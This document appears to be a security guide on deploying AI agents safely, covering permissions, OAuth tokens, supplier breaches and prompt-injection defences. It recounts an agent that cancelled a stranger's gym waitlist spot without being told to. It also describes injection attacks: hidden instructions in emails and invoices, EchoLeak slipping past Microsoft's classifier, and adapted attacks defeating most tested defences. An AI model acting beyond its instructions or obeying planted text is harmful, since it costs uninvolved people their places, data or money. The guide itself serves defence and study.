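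### Limits built into products

A developer can also restrict its own agent, for instance by blocking it from banking sites. Such limits are useful, but customers need to know exactly what they cover. Workday, which sells software for managing staff and finances, gives users of its in-house recruitment agents a factsheet listing what the agents can and cannot do, according to IMDA. The agents can compare candidates with a job's requirements and send reminders to interviewers, but they cannot make hiring or promotion decisions or change a worker's record. Buyers can ask any vendor for a similar list.

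Restrictions that a developer builds into its own app may not apply to other products that run on the same model. For example, The Next Web's *An AI agent deleted a stranger from a gym waitlist* points out that OpenClaw can run on Anthropic's Claude but is separate software that Anthropic does not make. The NCSC also warned against relying solely on the safeguards in AI models and the services around them, because people may find ways past them.

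The pharmaceutical company MSD buys business software from many vendors, and their products increasingly include agents. By default, and regardless of each vendor's choices, MSD keeps each agent inside its vendor's own product, so an agent in one system cannot act in another. MSD reasons that vendors test their agents within their own products and may not have tested every action that crosses from one product to another.

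The questions to ask a vendor before connecting an email, bank or health account are whether the agent can act in the account or only read it, which actions the product blocks, and whether an update can change that access or those blocks without notice.

### The gym booking

ABC News reported on 10 August 2026 that an Australian man named Andrew had asked OpenClaw, running on Claude, to book gym classes for him. The AI Incident Database dates the incident to 30 April. The agent found it could book classes much further ahead than the gym allowed. Andrew was also fourth on the waitlist for a full class, and he asked whether the agent could move him to the top. It reported that it had cancelled the first person's waitlist spot as a test and that Andrew was now third.

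Andrew told the agent to undo this, but it could not. According to The Next Web, the booking system checked a user's identity when someone made a reservation or joined a waitlist, but did not check whose reservation a user was cancelling. The agent could therefore remove a stranger but not put them back. With Andrew's approval, it then emailed the software company to report the flaw.

Accounts differ on the order of events, which affects who is to blame. In Schneier on Security's *AI Genie in the Wild* (2026) and Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* (2026), Andrew asks to move up the list, and the agent then reports removing a stranger. The Next Web, citing the ABC, says the agent cancelled the stranger's place before Andrew asked to move up. The security researcher Florian Roth argued that Andrew had asked for something no legitimate feature offered, so this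 was hardly a case of an agent out of control. That argument is much weaker if the cancellation came first. In both versions, nobody told the agent to remove anyone.

The day after the ABC's report, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) called the case an example of specification gaming. It advised individuals to restrict agents to low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and to avoid giving them broad access or decision-making authority. It also said a person should review and approve an agent's actions, particularly where the agent may deal with other companies' services or other users.

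The first part of that advice would not have prevented the incident. Booking a gym class is a very low-risk task for an agent and involves little sensitive information. The danger came from a flaw in somebody else's software, which Andrew had no way of knowing about. The low-risk rule did limit the harm to a lost place on a waitlist. The same behaviour in a hospital's appointment system could have made a patient lose their place in the queue for treatment.

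The advice about approval fits the case better. If the agent had asked for approval before cancelling another person's reservation, Andrew could have refused. The Next Web also reports an easier precaution from Graham Barlow of TechRadar. He now adds a line to every instruction telling the agent to use only the options open to an ordinary user and to ask before doing anything irreversible. That may help, but the NCSC warns against relying on prompts alone.

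The directorate did not say which accounts count as sensitive. Bank accounts and health records are sensitive in the ordinary sense. So is a person's main email account, since whoever controls it can get into their other accounts. Someone who wants help with bookings could open a separate mailbox for the agent and give it a booking account with no saved payment card.

### What the strict rule costs

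One objection to the low-risk rule is that it gives up most of what makes agents useful, since most office work involves customers, money or confidential files. Organisations also seem to be ignoring the rule. OCBC's agent reads clients' tax documents, and the six agencies acknowledge that agents are already used in critical infrastructure. These examples don't show how common such use is. Agents may still be rare outside large organisations and enthusiast circles, and The Next Web cites a WIRED article from August 2026 which reported that most people had never used one.

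If Dayos had limited its agent to low-severity, fully reversible requests, it would still have automated 60% of its helpdesk requests, compared with 90% when requests needing an engineer's approval are included. As a rough estimate, this fairly strict rule would have kept more than half the benefit by number of requests. It may have kept less by working time, since a failed connection between two systems takes longer to fix than a forgotten password. These figures also come from one helpdesk at a company that sells the agent, and a firm that mainly handles medical records would have far fewer low-risk tasks.

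The agencies accept that caution will limit efficiency gains, but write that until standards mature, organisations should put resilience, reversibility and risk containment first. The NCSC added that it understands the desire for the benefits and encourages adoption that starts small. This answers the complaint about lost benefits by treating the loss as temporary and the damage from a serious incident as worse. It does less to address the risk that staff will ignore the rule. If they find it unrealistic and connect agents to their own accounts without telling anyone, the agents end up with more access and less oversight than if the company had approved a limited version.

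### Progressive deployment

Under the agencies' progressive deployment approach, an organisation starts an agent with narrow access and close supervision, evaluates it continuously, and uses the results to decide whether to widen or reduce its access. IMDA suggests gradually widening who uses the agent, which tools it has, and which systems it can reach. The NCSC also suggests running the agent only during working hours at first, when more people are around to notice a problem, and extending to nights and weekends once the controls have proved effective.

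Singapore's Government Technology Agency (GovTech) began introducing coding agents in October 2025. At first, only its own employees could use them, and only on systems that were not critical infrastructure and held less data. The agents could not connect to outside tools through the Model Context Protocol while GovTech built central logging and a procedure for approving individual connections. It then began extending the agents to developers in other government bodies, with outside contractors to follow, and approved a design tool as the first connection.

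The six agencies do not specify how long a trial should last or how few errors it should produce, so each organisation has to choose its own limits. One month without mistakes is weak evidence. Suppose the invoice agent handles 300 invoices in a month without a mistake. If its true error rate is p and errors occur independently, the chance of this is (1 − p)³⁰⁰, which is still about 5% when p is 1%. By the usual 95% standard, the result therefore rules out only error rates above roughly 1%, or three wrong invoices a month.

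A clean month is even weaker evidence that the agent resists fraud, because perhaps nobody attacked. The company has to send the agent fake invoices with hidden instructions and see what it does. The fakes should look ordinary, since the agencies warn that models may behave differently when being evaluated.

The plan below is one way to apply this to the invoice agent. The company would set the amounts and periods itself.

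| Stage | What the agent receives | Evidence for the next stage | Reason to step back |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Copies | Past invoices and a supplier list without bank details, no live account | Its matches agree with the clerk's past decisions, and planted instructions have no effect | It follows a planted instruction |
| 2. Live reading | Read-only access to the invoice mailbox, while the clerk enters all payments | Several months in which the clerk corrects few matches | It tries to open or change something outside its task |
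| 3. Small drafts | Draft payments to known suppliers up to a fixed amount, in office hours | Corrections stay rare, and the payment software or the clerk stops every planted fraud | It drafts a payment to a wrong account, or corrections rise without explanation |
| 4. Wider drafts | Draft payments to all known suppliers, including overnight | No further stage | Any of the reasons above |

The agent cannot change bank details or agreed prices, add a supplier or release a payment at any stage of the plan. A company that follows the low-risk rule strictly would stop after the first stage, and might question even that, since old invoices also show account numbers and prices. If it treats the rule as a starting point, it could go on to the third or fourth stage, but it should write down why the benefit justifies the added risk.

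An agent can also lose access even if it has made no mistake. IMDA recommends a new review when the underlying model, a tool, the business context, or legal requirements change. A new model may behave differently from the one that passed the trial, so the trial results are weaker evidence of how it will behave. The company that rents its invoice agent therefore needs the vendor to announce such changes in advance. The Five Eyes guidance also recommends rules that automatically restrict an agent's permissions when it behaves unexpectedly, which helps when problems first appear at night and staff may be away.

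Withdrawing an agent only works if someone can take over its tasks. IMDA warns that staff may forget how to do a critical process by hand once agents do it. If a clerk keeps processing a few invoices herself each week, the company can shut the agent off on any day and still pay its suppliers.

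## What identity, permissions and credentials should an agent get?

The national cyber agencies recommend that each agent have its own identity, only the permissions its task needs, and credentials that expire soon. An identity is the name that identifies a person or program to other systems. A credential, such as a password or a key, proves that identity. Giving an agent an employee's login avoids this setup, but it makes the agent's access hard to limit and its actions hard to trace.

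### The trouble with a borrowed login

If a company lets the invoice agent use its finance manager's login, it cannot stop the agent from releasing payments without also stopping her. Changing the password after a strange payment locks out both of them, just when she needs to check the account. The bank's records also show only that a payment was made with her login at 16:40, not whether she or the agent released it.

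Under the Five Eyes guidance, developers should therefore build each agent as a "distinct principal", an actor that other systems recognise in its own right, with its own keys or certificates. In August the NCSC also recommended a unique identity for each agent, separate from those of human users and individual systems, as Turner reports. OpenAI, which sells agents and has an interest in making them look manageable, gives the same advice in *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), a guide for security chiefs. NIST's cybersecurity centre, NCCoE, was more tentative. In the concept paper of February 2026, it planned to explore how access systems could tell agents from people, but did not yet recommend a method.

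An agent can prove its identity with a pair of cryptographic keys. The software around the model keeps the private key secret, and the service it connects to holds the public one. The service sends a random number, the agent's software signs it with the private key, and the service checks the signature with the public key. Someone who records the exchange cannot reuse it, because the next number will be different. The six agencies want proof in both directions, so that the agent's software can also check that it has reached the real service. They also recommend a register of approved agents and their roles. Systems should refuse any agent or key missing from the register, and staff should regularly compare the register with the agents that are running.

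An agent with its own identity can still be misused. In the agencies' example, the software-update agent could have deleted the firewall logs for an unauthorised employee even with its own identity. The system that holds the logs also needs to know who the agent is acting for, and should refuse unless both the agent and that person are authorised to delete them.

A supplier's email starts each of the invoice agent's tasks, so the company has to decide whose authority the agent works under. It could have the finance manager authorise the agent to read invoices and draft payments, and treat the email only as material to process.

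### One request, step by step

Many online services handle this kind of access with OAuth, a standard that lets a person give an application limited access to an account without sharing the password. The steps below show one way to combine OAuth with the agencies' other measures when the invoice agent reads a message.

1. The finance manager signs in on the mail provider's own page. The page names the application and lists the permissions it wants, which OAuth calls scopes. The list includes reading messages but not sending them, and she approves it.
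2. The provider issues an access token, a string of characters that works only for those scopes and for a limited time. It often adds a refresh token, which the application can exchange for a new access token when the old one expires.
3. An invoice arrives. The agent writes a request to read it and sends the request to a proxy, a program between the agent and outside services. The request contains no token.
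4. The proxy asks a central policy service whether this agent may read this message now.
5. If the answer is yes, the proxy adds the access token and forwards the request. The mail service checks the token's scope and expiry time and returns the message.
6. The access token expires after, say, 15 minutes. If the company suspects a problem before then, it revokes both tokens.

The NCSC suggested such proxies in its August advice, according to Turner. The token never enters the text that the model reads, so instructions in white text on an invoice cannot make the model reveal it. They can still make the model write a harmful request, and the proxy will add the token to that request unless the policy check stops it.

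The policy check matters because scopes are coarse. A scope may allow an agent to draft payments, but it usually cannot express a rule such as "only to suppliers in our database, and only up to 2,000 pounds". The Five Eyes guidance recommends checking identity and authorisation centrally for every request, and gives a hypothetical example of the risk of not doing so. An organisation lets an agent sort customer support tickets and connects a third-party scheduling tool, approving the tool's broad access once, at start-up. An attacker then takes over the tool. Because the agent still relies on the old approval, the attacker can use sensitive account functions and then move on to the agents that handle billing and refunds.

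Checking every request against an agent's limits can still let through actions outside its task. OpenAI describes an invoice agent that notices a document-signing subscription is about to lapse and tries to renew it to keep processing invoices. The supplier and amount may be within the agent's limits, but renewing commits the company to a contract, which nobody asked the agent to do. The company could prevent this by requiring every draft payment to refer to an invoice and an existing order.

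OpenAI also recommends narrowing access for each task. When someone gives the agent a task, the system creates a token that records the agent, the person and the purpose. The agent's software exchanges this token for short-lived credentials, each for one resource and one action. An agent checking an invoice would hold a credential for reading the supplier's record but none for the bank.

Revoking a token may not end access immediately. Some tokens are signed so that a service can verify them without contacting the provider that issued them, and the service may keep accepting a revoked token until it expires. OpenAI's advice is to stop issuing new credentials, end the agent's running tasks, pass the revocation on to every connected system, and then verify that the old access has ended.

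### The invoice agent's permissions, line by line

The Five Eyes guidance advises limiting an agent's access to the exact resources, operations and time periods a task needs. The table applies this to the invoice agent. In the careless grant, the company has lent the agent the finance manager's login.

| Permission | Careless grant | Minimal grant | What the minimal grant prevents |
|---|---|---|---|
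| Read email | Every mailbox the manager can open | Invoice mailbox only | Reading staff or legal correspondence |
| Change email | Move and delete anything | Add a "processed" label | Destroying the original invoice |
| Send email | To anyone, in the manager's name | None, the clerk sends queries | Mailing out prices or bank details |
| Agreed prices | Read and change | Read | Raising a price to clear a mismatch |
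| Suppliers' bank details | Read and change | Read | Redirecting a payment to a fraudster |
| New suppliers | Add | None | Inventing a supplier and paying it |
| Past payments | All, including salaries | Payments to the supplier on the invoice | Seeing salaries, while still spotting duplicates |
| New payments | Draft and release any amount | Draft to known suppliers, up to a fixed amount | Sending money without the clerk |
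| Its own access | Connect further applications | None | Widening its own permissions |
| Credential | A password with no expiry date | A 15-minute token for each service | Months of use by a thief |

With the minimal grant, a fake invoice in a real supplier's name can still lead the agent to draft a payment. If the clerk misses it, the money goes to the real supplier's account. The company can ask for it back, and the fraudster gains nothing unless he also controls that account.

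Some services do not offer permissions this narrow. A mail provider may have a scope for reading a whole mailbox but none for a single folder. The company can then set up a separate mailbox that receives only invoices. If the bank offers only a full user role, the agent could prepare a payment file for the clerk to upload, so it would need no access to the bank.

### A 90-day token and a 15-minute token

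Many OAuth tokens work for anyone who holds them, so their lifetime limits how long a thief can use them. The NCSC asks for the shortest viable lifetime, and the six agencies want credentials that expire when the job is complete. Neither names a maximum. If a thief steals a token at a random point in its life, he has on average 45 days left to use it if it lasts 90 days, and seven and a half minutes if it lasts 15 minutes.

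| What happens | 90-day token | 15-minute token |
|---|---|---|
| A thief finds a token in last week's backup | Up to 83 days of access | No access |
| He copies a token in use | 45 days on average | 7.5 minutes on average |
| He also copies a 90-day refresh token | Up to 90 days, or longer if he can renew it | The same |
| He controls the server that receives new tokens | Until removed, then up to 90 days | Until removed, then up to 15 minutes |
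| Hidden text manipulates the agent | He needs no token | He needs no token |

The third row is easy to overlook because a vendor can advertise 15-minute access tokens and still expose its customers for months if it stores long-lived refresh tokens beside them. One remedy, which the Five Eyes guidance recommends, is to require a fresh cryptographic proof before each privileged request. A stolen token is then useless without the agent's private key, though a thief who controls the server may be able to use that key too.

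A credential that lasts only 15 minutes may still give a thief enough time to copy a mailbox. A program that downloads ten messages a second would collect 9,000 in that time, or two and a half years' worth for a company that receives 300 invoices a month. A narrow scope and a limit on requests per minute do more against this kind of theft than a shorter lifetime.

Short token lifetimes also have drawbacks. An agent on a long task has to renew its access repeatedly, so it stops working if the system that issues tokens fails. That system also becomes an attractive target, since whoever controls it can issue themselves tokens.

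### What NIST proposes and leaves open

In its concept paper, NCCoE suggests adapting existing standards to agents instead of inventing new ones. It considers OAuth for granting and limiting access, and these further standards:

- OpenID Connect, which builds on OAuth, provides signed information about who has logged in.
- SPIFFE gives each running program a cryptographic identity. SPIRE, software that implements it, checks what the program is before issuing that identity.
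- SCIM automates the creation, updating and removal of accounts across many systems, so a company could remove a retired agent everywhere at once.
- Next Generation Access Control decides requests by the attributes of users and resources, and can update its rules when something happens.

In the company's payment software, SPIFFE could establish that a request comes from the invoice agent, OpenID Connect could establish that the finance manager logged in to authorise it, and OAuth could establish that the agent may draft payments. The Model Context Protocol already relies on OAuth and OpenID Connect.

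In the paper, NCCoE asked about the harder problems, including how to apply least privilege when nobody can fully predict which actions an agent will need. The invoice agent's task is regular enough for a table of permissions, but a general assistant may need the calendar one day and the travel budget the next. NCCoE also asked how to issue and revoke agents' keys, whether an agent's identity should be permanent or last for one task, and how to judge the sensitivity of data that an agent has combined from several sources, each of which the user may see separately. The project covers agents inside organisations and excludes external agents from untrusted sources. It may later cover public-facing or personal agents.

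Delegation is the largest gap. The paper includes questions about how to handle authority when an agent acts "on behalf of" someone and how to link the agent's identity to a person's, but it does not separately discuss an agent that passes work to another agent.

The invoice agent might ask a second agent, run by another company, to check whether a supplier is still trading. If the invoice agent passes on its own token, the second agent can draft payments too. If the second agent uses only its own identity, the supplier database receives no evidence that the request began with the finance department, and may allow or refuse it for the wrong reason. The second agent should instead present a narrower token that names the finance manager, the invoice agent and the second agent in order, permits one lookup, and expires within minutes.

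The Five Eyes guidance says, roughly, that agents should not change their own privileges, and should delegate without approval only if the delegation has an expiry time and a record of who granted what to whom. The agencies do not specify a format for that record, so two companies could both follow the advice and be unable to read each other's tokens. OpenAI cites a proposal for agent authentication and authorisation submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops internet standards, but notes that it is an individual draft and not a standard. Until companies agree on a format, a cautious company can keep delegation inside a single product or prohibit it.

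### Salesloft Drift, 2025

Salesloft sells Drift, a chatbot for company websites. Customers connected Drift to Salesforce, where they keep client and sales records, and Drift held the OAuth tokens for those connections. According to Clari/Salesloft's *Trust Center*, an attacker had access between March and June 2025 to the GitHub account that held Salesloft's code. The attacker then entered Drift's Amazon cloud environment, took customers' tokens, and used them from 8 to 18 August to copy data from customers' Salesforce accounts.

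*Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025), written for Google, reports that the attacker mainly wanted more credentials. The attacker searched the copied records for passwords, Amazon cloud keys and tokens for the data platform Snowflake. Cancelling the Drift tokens on 20 August did not cancel these, so customers had to find and replace each one.

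Salesloft initially said the theft affected only customers who had connected Drift to Salesforce. Google found on 28 August that the attacker had also used tokens for Drift's email connection to enter a very small number of Google Workspace accounts. Elastic, a software company that used Drift, reported that its Salesforce data was safe but the email connection had exposed one account.

The case supports narrow grants. Larsen and colleagues state that the attacker could only have entered Google Workspace accounts that their owners had connected to Drift. The case also shows an advantage of OAuth over API keys. Salesloft invalidated the affected OAuth tokens for all customers by replacing its own central keys, while customers who had connected Drift with API keys had to revoke those keys one by one.

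It is unclear whether shorter token lifetimes would have stopped the attacker, who used Drift's tokens for over a week. Access tokens that lasted 15 minutes would have expired, but Drift also had refresh tokens, which can be used to get new ones. Neither Salesloft nor Google reports whether the attacker stole refresh tokens or how long the stolen tokens were valid. Restricting the tokens to known IP addresses might have helped more. Clari/Salesloft published the addresses Drift used, and the attacker connected from others, including some on the anonymising network Tor. Salesforce accounts that accepted Drift's tokens only from Drift's own addresses would have refused those connections.

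A proxy that hides keys from the model would not have helped, because the attacker went directly to where Drift stored them. Such a proxy also needs its own key store, which attackers can target in the same way. CyberScoop noted in September 2025 that Salesloft had not explained why the tokens were in that cloud environment. SpecterOps' *The Salesloft–Drift Breach* (2025) argues that customers regarded Drift as an approved Salesforce app, but the safety of their data also depended on Salesloft's cloud.

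### Context.ai and Vercel, 2026

In June 2025, Context.ai released an office suite whose AI agents could act in a user's other applications. Its *Security Update* (2026) states that in March 2026 the company found an intruder in its cloud environment, informed one customer and shut the environment down. On 19 April, after hearing from the hosting company Vercel, Context.ai announced that the intruder had probably also taken users' OAuth tokens. Vercel was not a customer, but at least one of its employees had signed up with a work account and granted "Allow All" permissions.

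Vercel's bulletin (2026) describes the rest of the attack path. The attacker took over the employee's Google Workspace account, then the employee's Vercel account, and from there reached some customers' environment variables. Programs read these settings when they run, and they often include passwords and keys. Customers can mark variables as sensitive so that nobody can read them back, but the attacker obtained some that were not marked. Vercel closed the incident on 16 October.

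Vercel and Context.ai describe the same sequence of events but emphasise different failures. Context.ai says Vercel's settings appear to have let an employee grant such broad access. Vercel traces the incident to Context.ai's breach and does not discuss those settings. Neither explains how access to a Google account led to access to the Vercel account. Trend Micro dates the start to about February 2026, when password-stealing malware infected Context.ai. Neither company mentions the malware.

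The clearest mistake was granting the application such broad permissions. An employee who wants help with a presentation does not need to give an application every permission it requests. Requiring administrator approval for new applications could have blocked the connection before any token was issued.

The delay in March is also a good argument for short token lifetimes. Shutting down Context.ai's servers did not cancel the Google-issued tokens that the intruder had already copied. Someone had to revoke them, and Context.ai did not yet know they had been stolen. An access token with an expiry date stops working even if nobody has noticed the theft, but a thief who also has a refresh token can get a new one. Agarwal explains in *What the Vercel Context.ai Incident Means for You* that applications like this one store both access and refresh tokens on their servers.

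Giving each application a separate identity also helped with the response to the breach. Vercel published the identifier of Context.ai's application so that other organisations could search their accounts for it, since hundreds of users may have been affected.

In both incidents, attackers stole tokens from a supplier, and no agent misread an instruction. The incidents are good evidence that stored tokens attract thieves and that broad permissions make a theft worse, but weaker evidence for measures that protect against a manipulated agent, such as hiding keys from the model. Nobody has measured how much shorter token lifetimes would have reduced the damage.

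People who use an assistant privately can remove connected applications they no longer need. Google and other large providers list these in an account's security settings. Removing an application does not protect information that someone has already copied, so if a thief may have read the mailbox through it, the owner should also change any passwords that were in the messages.

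## How can sensitive data be protected when the agent reads untrusted content?

The most dependable protection is to keep sensitive data apart from text that strangers can write, or to give the agent no way to send the data out. Filters and better-trained models also help, and some 2026 models resist hidden instructions far better than their predecessors, but no developer can promise that every attack will fail. Narrow permissions alone are not enough for the invoice agent, because its job is to read strangers' mail and compare it with confidential records.

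### The lethal trifecta

An agent can leak data if it has access to private data, reads content that an outsider may have written, and can communicate with the outside world. The software developer Simon Willison (2025) named this combination in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*. Removing any one of the three prevents an outsider from stealing the data this way. For instance, if the agent reads no untrusted content, an outsider can't instruct it to send the data.

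The invoice agent, as the company first set it up, has all three. Anyone can email it, it can read every supplier's agreed prices, and it can reply to anyone. A sender could hide an instruction in a PDF telling the agent to reply with a competitor's prices. Under the minimal permissions in the previous section, the agent can no longer send email, which removes the obvious way to leak those prices.

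Willison points out that any tool that can make a web request can carry data out, even one that loads an image or offers a link for the user to click. The invoice agent writes notes for the clerk, and a link in one of them could contain a price list. Data could also leave in the text that accompanies a payment, because the supplier can read it. The payment software could accept only a short invoice number there.

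People who connect tools themselves can assemble the trifecta without noticing. Willison describes a connector for GitHub, the code-hosting site, that had all three abilities. It could read public reports anyone can file, access private code and publish changes. A vendor that tests its own product still cannot protect a customer who adds somebody else's connector to it.

The trifecta describes only data theft. A fraudster who wants the agent to replace a supplier's bank details does not need the agent to send anything out.

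### EchoLeak

The best-documented case of the trifecta in a widely used product is EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711), a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can draw on a user's emails and files. The security researchers Aim Labs analysed it in 2025. An attacker only had to send the victim an email containing hidden instructions. If Copilot later read that email while helping the user, the instructions could make it leak private data without the user clicking on anything.

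Microsoft had installed a classifier, a program that sorts text into harmless and suspicious, to catch this kind of attack. According to *EchoLeak* (2025), the email got past it, and later steps of the attack got past further safeguards. This one case shows that a large developer's filter can miss a serious attack, but not how often such filters fail.

The other accounts do not support the claim in *The Chronos Vulnerability* (2026) that EchoLeak was used for mass data theft. Willison lists EchoLeak, a flaw in Copilot, among those that researchers reported, and says vendors promptly fixed almost all of them, usually by blocking the route attackers used to get data out. Those fixes left the model as easy to manipulate as before, but stopped it from sending stolen data to the attacker.

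### Meta's Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) widens the trifecta to cover harmful changes as well as theft. Until researchers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have no more than two of these properties in one session:

- [A] It processes untrustworthy inputs.
- [B] It has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- [C] It changes something or communicates externally.

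A session here means a stretch of work that starts with no earlier text in the model's context. If a task needs all three properties in one session, the agent should not work autonomously. A person must approve its actions, or the company needs another reliable check.

The invoice agent could meet the rule in several ways. With [A] and [B], it would read invoices and list them beside the matching records, and the clerk would enter the payments. With [A] and [C], it would put invoices in a queue without seeing any supplier records. With [B] and [C], it would draft payments from orders that staff had entered and never open the mailbox. For an email assistant, Meta suggests another version of [B] and [C], in which the assistant reads messages only from trustworthy senders. This would protect an invoice agent less, since a criminal may have taken over a real supplier's mailbox.

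Starting a new session also helps less than it seems to if the agent keeps notes, because a hidden instruction copied into those notes is still untrusted text when the agent reads them in a later session.

Meta says the rule does not cover an agent's own mistakes, excessive privileges or less serious results of an injection, such as misinformation in the agent's answer. For the invoice agent, such misinformation could be serious. An [A] and [B] agent cannot pay anyone, but hidden text could make it report that a false invoice matches its order, and the clerk might pay the invoice based on that report. To catch the error, she would have to see the order itself next to the invoice.

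The rule comes from reasoning about how attacks work. Meta illustrates it with hypothetical agents and does not measure how many attacks it prevents.

### Dropping to the sender's privileges

David C's rule of thumb, taken from Willison and Bista, is that a model's privileges should drop to those of whoever wrote the text it is processing. This is stricter than Meta's Rule of Two. An agent that reads invoices and supplier records without changing anything satisfies the Rule of Two. It breaks David C's rule, because a stranger who emails an invoice has no right to read the supplier database.

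The company can follow the stricter rule by splitting the work. One model reads the emailed invoice with only the permissions a stranger would have, so it can only submit the invoice's details. Ordinary software then looks up the order and drafts the payment with the finance department's permissions, so no model with access to the records reads the email.

| Version of the invoice agent | Trifecta | Rule of Two | Privileges drop to the sender's |
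|---|---|---|---|
| As first set up, with replies to anyone and editable records | All three present | Breaks it | Breaks it |
| Minimal permissions, drafts payments for the clerk | No email route out, others need checking | Meets it only if the clerk really checks each payment | Breaks it |
| Reads invoices and records, changes nothing | No route out if its notes cannot contain links | Meets it | Breaks it |
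| One model reads, ordinary software matches and drafts | Avoided | Meets it | Meets it |

### Six designs that keep outside text away from decisions

In *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) describe several ways to split an agent's work. They doubt that a general-purpose agent can offer reliable guarantees while both the agent and its defences depend on current language models. They propose limiting what agents can do, so that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text cannot trigger a harmful action.

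| Pattern | What it separates | What hidden text can still do | What the user gives up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results | Nothing, if it is in the results | Any request the developers did not foresee |
| Plan then execute | The model fixes its list of actions before it reads outside data | Change the content of a planned action, such as the body of an email | Tasks where the next step depends on the last result |
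| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and returns a restricted answer, such as yes or no | Falsify the answer about its own document | Tasks that do not divide up this way |
| Dual LLM | The model with tools never reads outside text, and the model that reads it has no tools | Falsify the extracted values or a drafted reply | Tasks where outside text has to supply new instructions |
| Code then execute | The model writes a complete program before any outside data arrives | Falsify data that passes through the program | Tasks that nobody can program in advance |
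| Context minimisation | The system deletes the user's request once it has become a database query | Affect the query, but not the wording of the answer | Follow-up questions that depend on the deleted text |

The last pattern protects against the user, or against text the user has pasted in by mistake, while the others mainly protect against third parties. For example, a user might ask an assistant that follows the plan-then-execute pattern to email the day's schedule to his boss. The assistant decides to read the calendar and email the boss before reading any calendar entries, so a hostile entry cannot add a second recipient, but it can change what the email says.

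The dual LLM pattern, which Beurer-Kellner and colleagues credit to Willison, suits the invoice agent best. It could work like this:

1. The finance manager tells the controlling model to process the new invoices. This model can call tools but never opens an invoice.
2. A second model, without tools, reads one PDF and returns the order number, the amount and the account number.
3. Ordinary software checks the format. An order number must consist of digits, so a sentence in that field fails.
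4. The software compares the values with the order and the supplier's record, and gives the controlling model only the answer "match" or "no match".
5. If they match, the controlling model requests a draft payment. The software fills in the account number from the record, and the clerk releases the payment.

White text on the invoice can still make the second model return a false amount, but that amount would then have to match a real order. The text cannot change a record, reach another supplier's prices or alter how the agent treats the next invoice.

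This design handles unusual invoices less well. If a supplier writes that it has split an order into two deliveries and will bill each separately, a general agent could read the explanation and adjust, but the controlling model never receives it, so the invoice goes to the clerk. For routine invoices, the company may have built something close to conventional software that uses a language model to read the invoices, which is sensible if the task allows it.

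Code-then-execute takes this furthest. Its best-known version is CaMeL, published in 2025 by Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich. David C calls it one of the first major publications on preventing prompt injection through design. The model turns the user's request into an explicit program, and outside data only passes through that program. Because the program shows where each value comes from, ordinary software could block a payment to an account number that came from an email instead of the supplier database. This design guarantees which actions run and in what order, but not that the data is true. According to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots*, Microsoft has developed a related system, FIDES, that controls how information flows through an agent.

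How much usefulness an agent loses under these designs depends on the task. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues think an email and calendar assistant would lose little from planning in advance, because its choice of steps should rarely depend on what a stranger wrote. A database assistant loses more, since it can no longer look at its results and decide whether they answer the question. Their paper describes these losses but does not count failed tasks, so a company has to do that itself. It could run last month's 300 invoices through the design and count how many the clerk would have to handle.

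Only the people who build an agent can use these designs. Willison notes that they don't help people who combine ready-made tools, and he advises them to avoid the trifecta altogether.

### Defences against attackers who adapt

Other defences try to make the model ignore hidden instructions, or to detect them before they do harm, without limiting what the agent can do. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini et al., 2025), researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several other organisations tested 12 of these defences. Earlier evaluations had reported near-zero attack success rates for most of them, usually against a fixed set of known attacks. The researchers instead adapted their attacks to each defence and kept improving them, using three kinds of automated search and a public competition with more than 500 participants.

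The attacks got past most of the 12 defences more than 90% of the time. The table covers only the defences against prompt injection, because some of the 12 address a different problem, users who try to make a chatbot break its rules.

| Type of defence | How it works | Success of adapted attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | Marks trusted text or repeats the user's request | Over 95% against both defences, from as low as 1% with known attacks |
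| Training | Trains the model on examples of attacks | 96% against one defence, from 2%, and every case against another |
| Filtering | A separate program flags suspicious text | Over 90% against three filters, 71% against a fourth |
| Hidden checks | Looks for signs that the text has changed the model's behaviour | 95% against one defence when the attacker knew its design, 76% when he did not |

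Nasr and colleagues warn against comparing the defences with each other, because they tested each one using its own test procedure. On a subset of cases that the automated search and the human participants both tried, the search succeeded in 69% and the participants collectively succeeded in all of them.

The test deliberately favours the attacker, who has ample computing power and sometimes sees the filter's confidence score after each try. A fraudster who emails invoices to a company doesn't see that score, but he may be able to buy the same product and practise on his own copy.

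None of the 12 defences removes a permission from the agent or fixes its actions in advance. The results are therefore strong evidence against relying on a model or a filter to recognise attacks, but not against the six designs above.

### How often attacks succeed against current models

The largest public test is a competition run by the security company Gray Swan with the UK AI Security Institute, its US counterpart CAISI and several model developers. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models from late 2025, and 8,648 (about 3%) succeeded. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, and more capable models were not reliably more robust.

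In 32 of the 41 scenarios, an attack counted as a success only if the agent did something harmful and its final answer gave no sign of it. In one scenario, a marketing email makes an assistant mark an urgent contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. A clerk who reads only the invoice agent's final report could miss such an attack.

Dziemian and colleagues call their rates an upper bound for single-step attacks like these. Participants saw the conversation up to the attack and knew exactly which action to target, information a real attacker would seldom have. According to *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), Gray Swan has repeated the competition several times in 2026 and has also set up a three-week public contest against agents in the form customers use.

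Anthropic used a later set of attacks from this project in its July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5, which reports the model's test results. The set contains 1,130 attacks that had worked on several models, across 28 scenarios. The table gives the chance that an attacker succeeds at least once in 15 attempts.

| Model | Developer | Success within 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 2.0% |
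| Claude Mythos 5 | Anthropic | 2.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 5.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Anthropic | 5.9% |
| Muse Spark | Meta | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | OpenAI | 30.4% |
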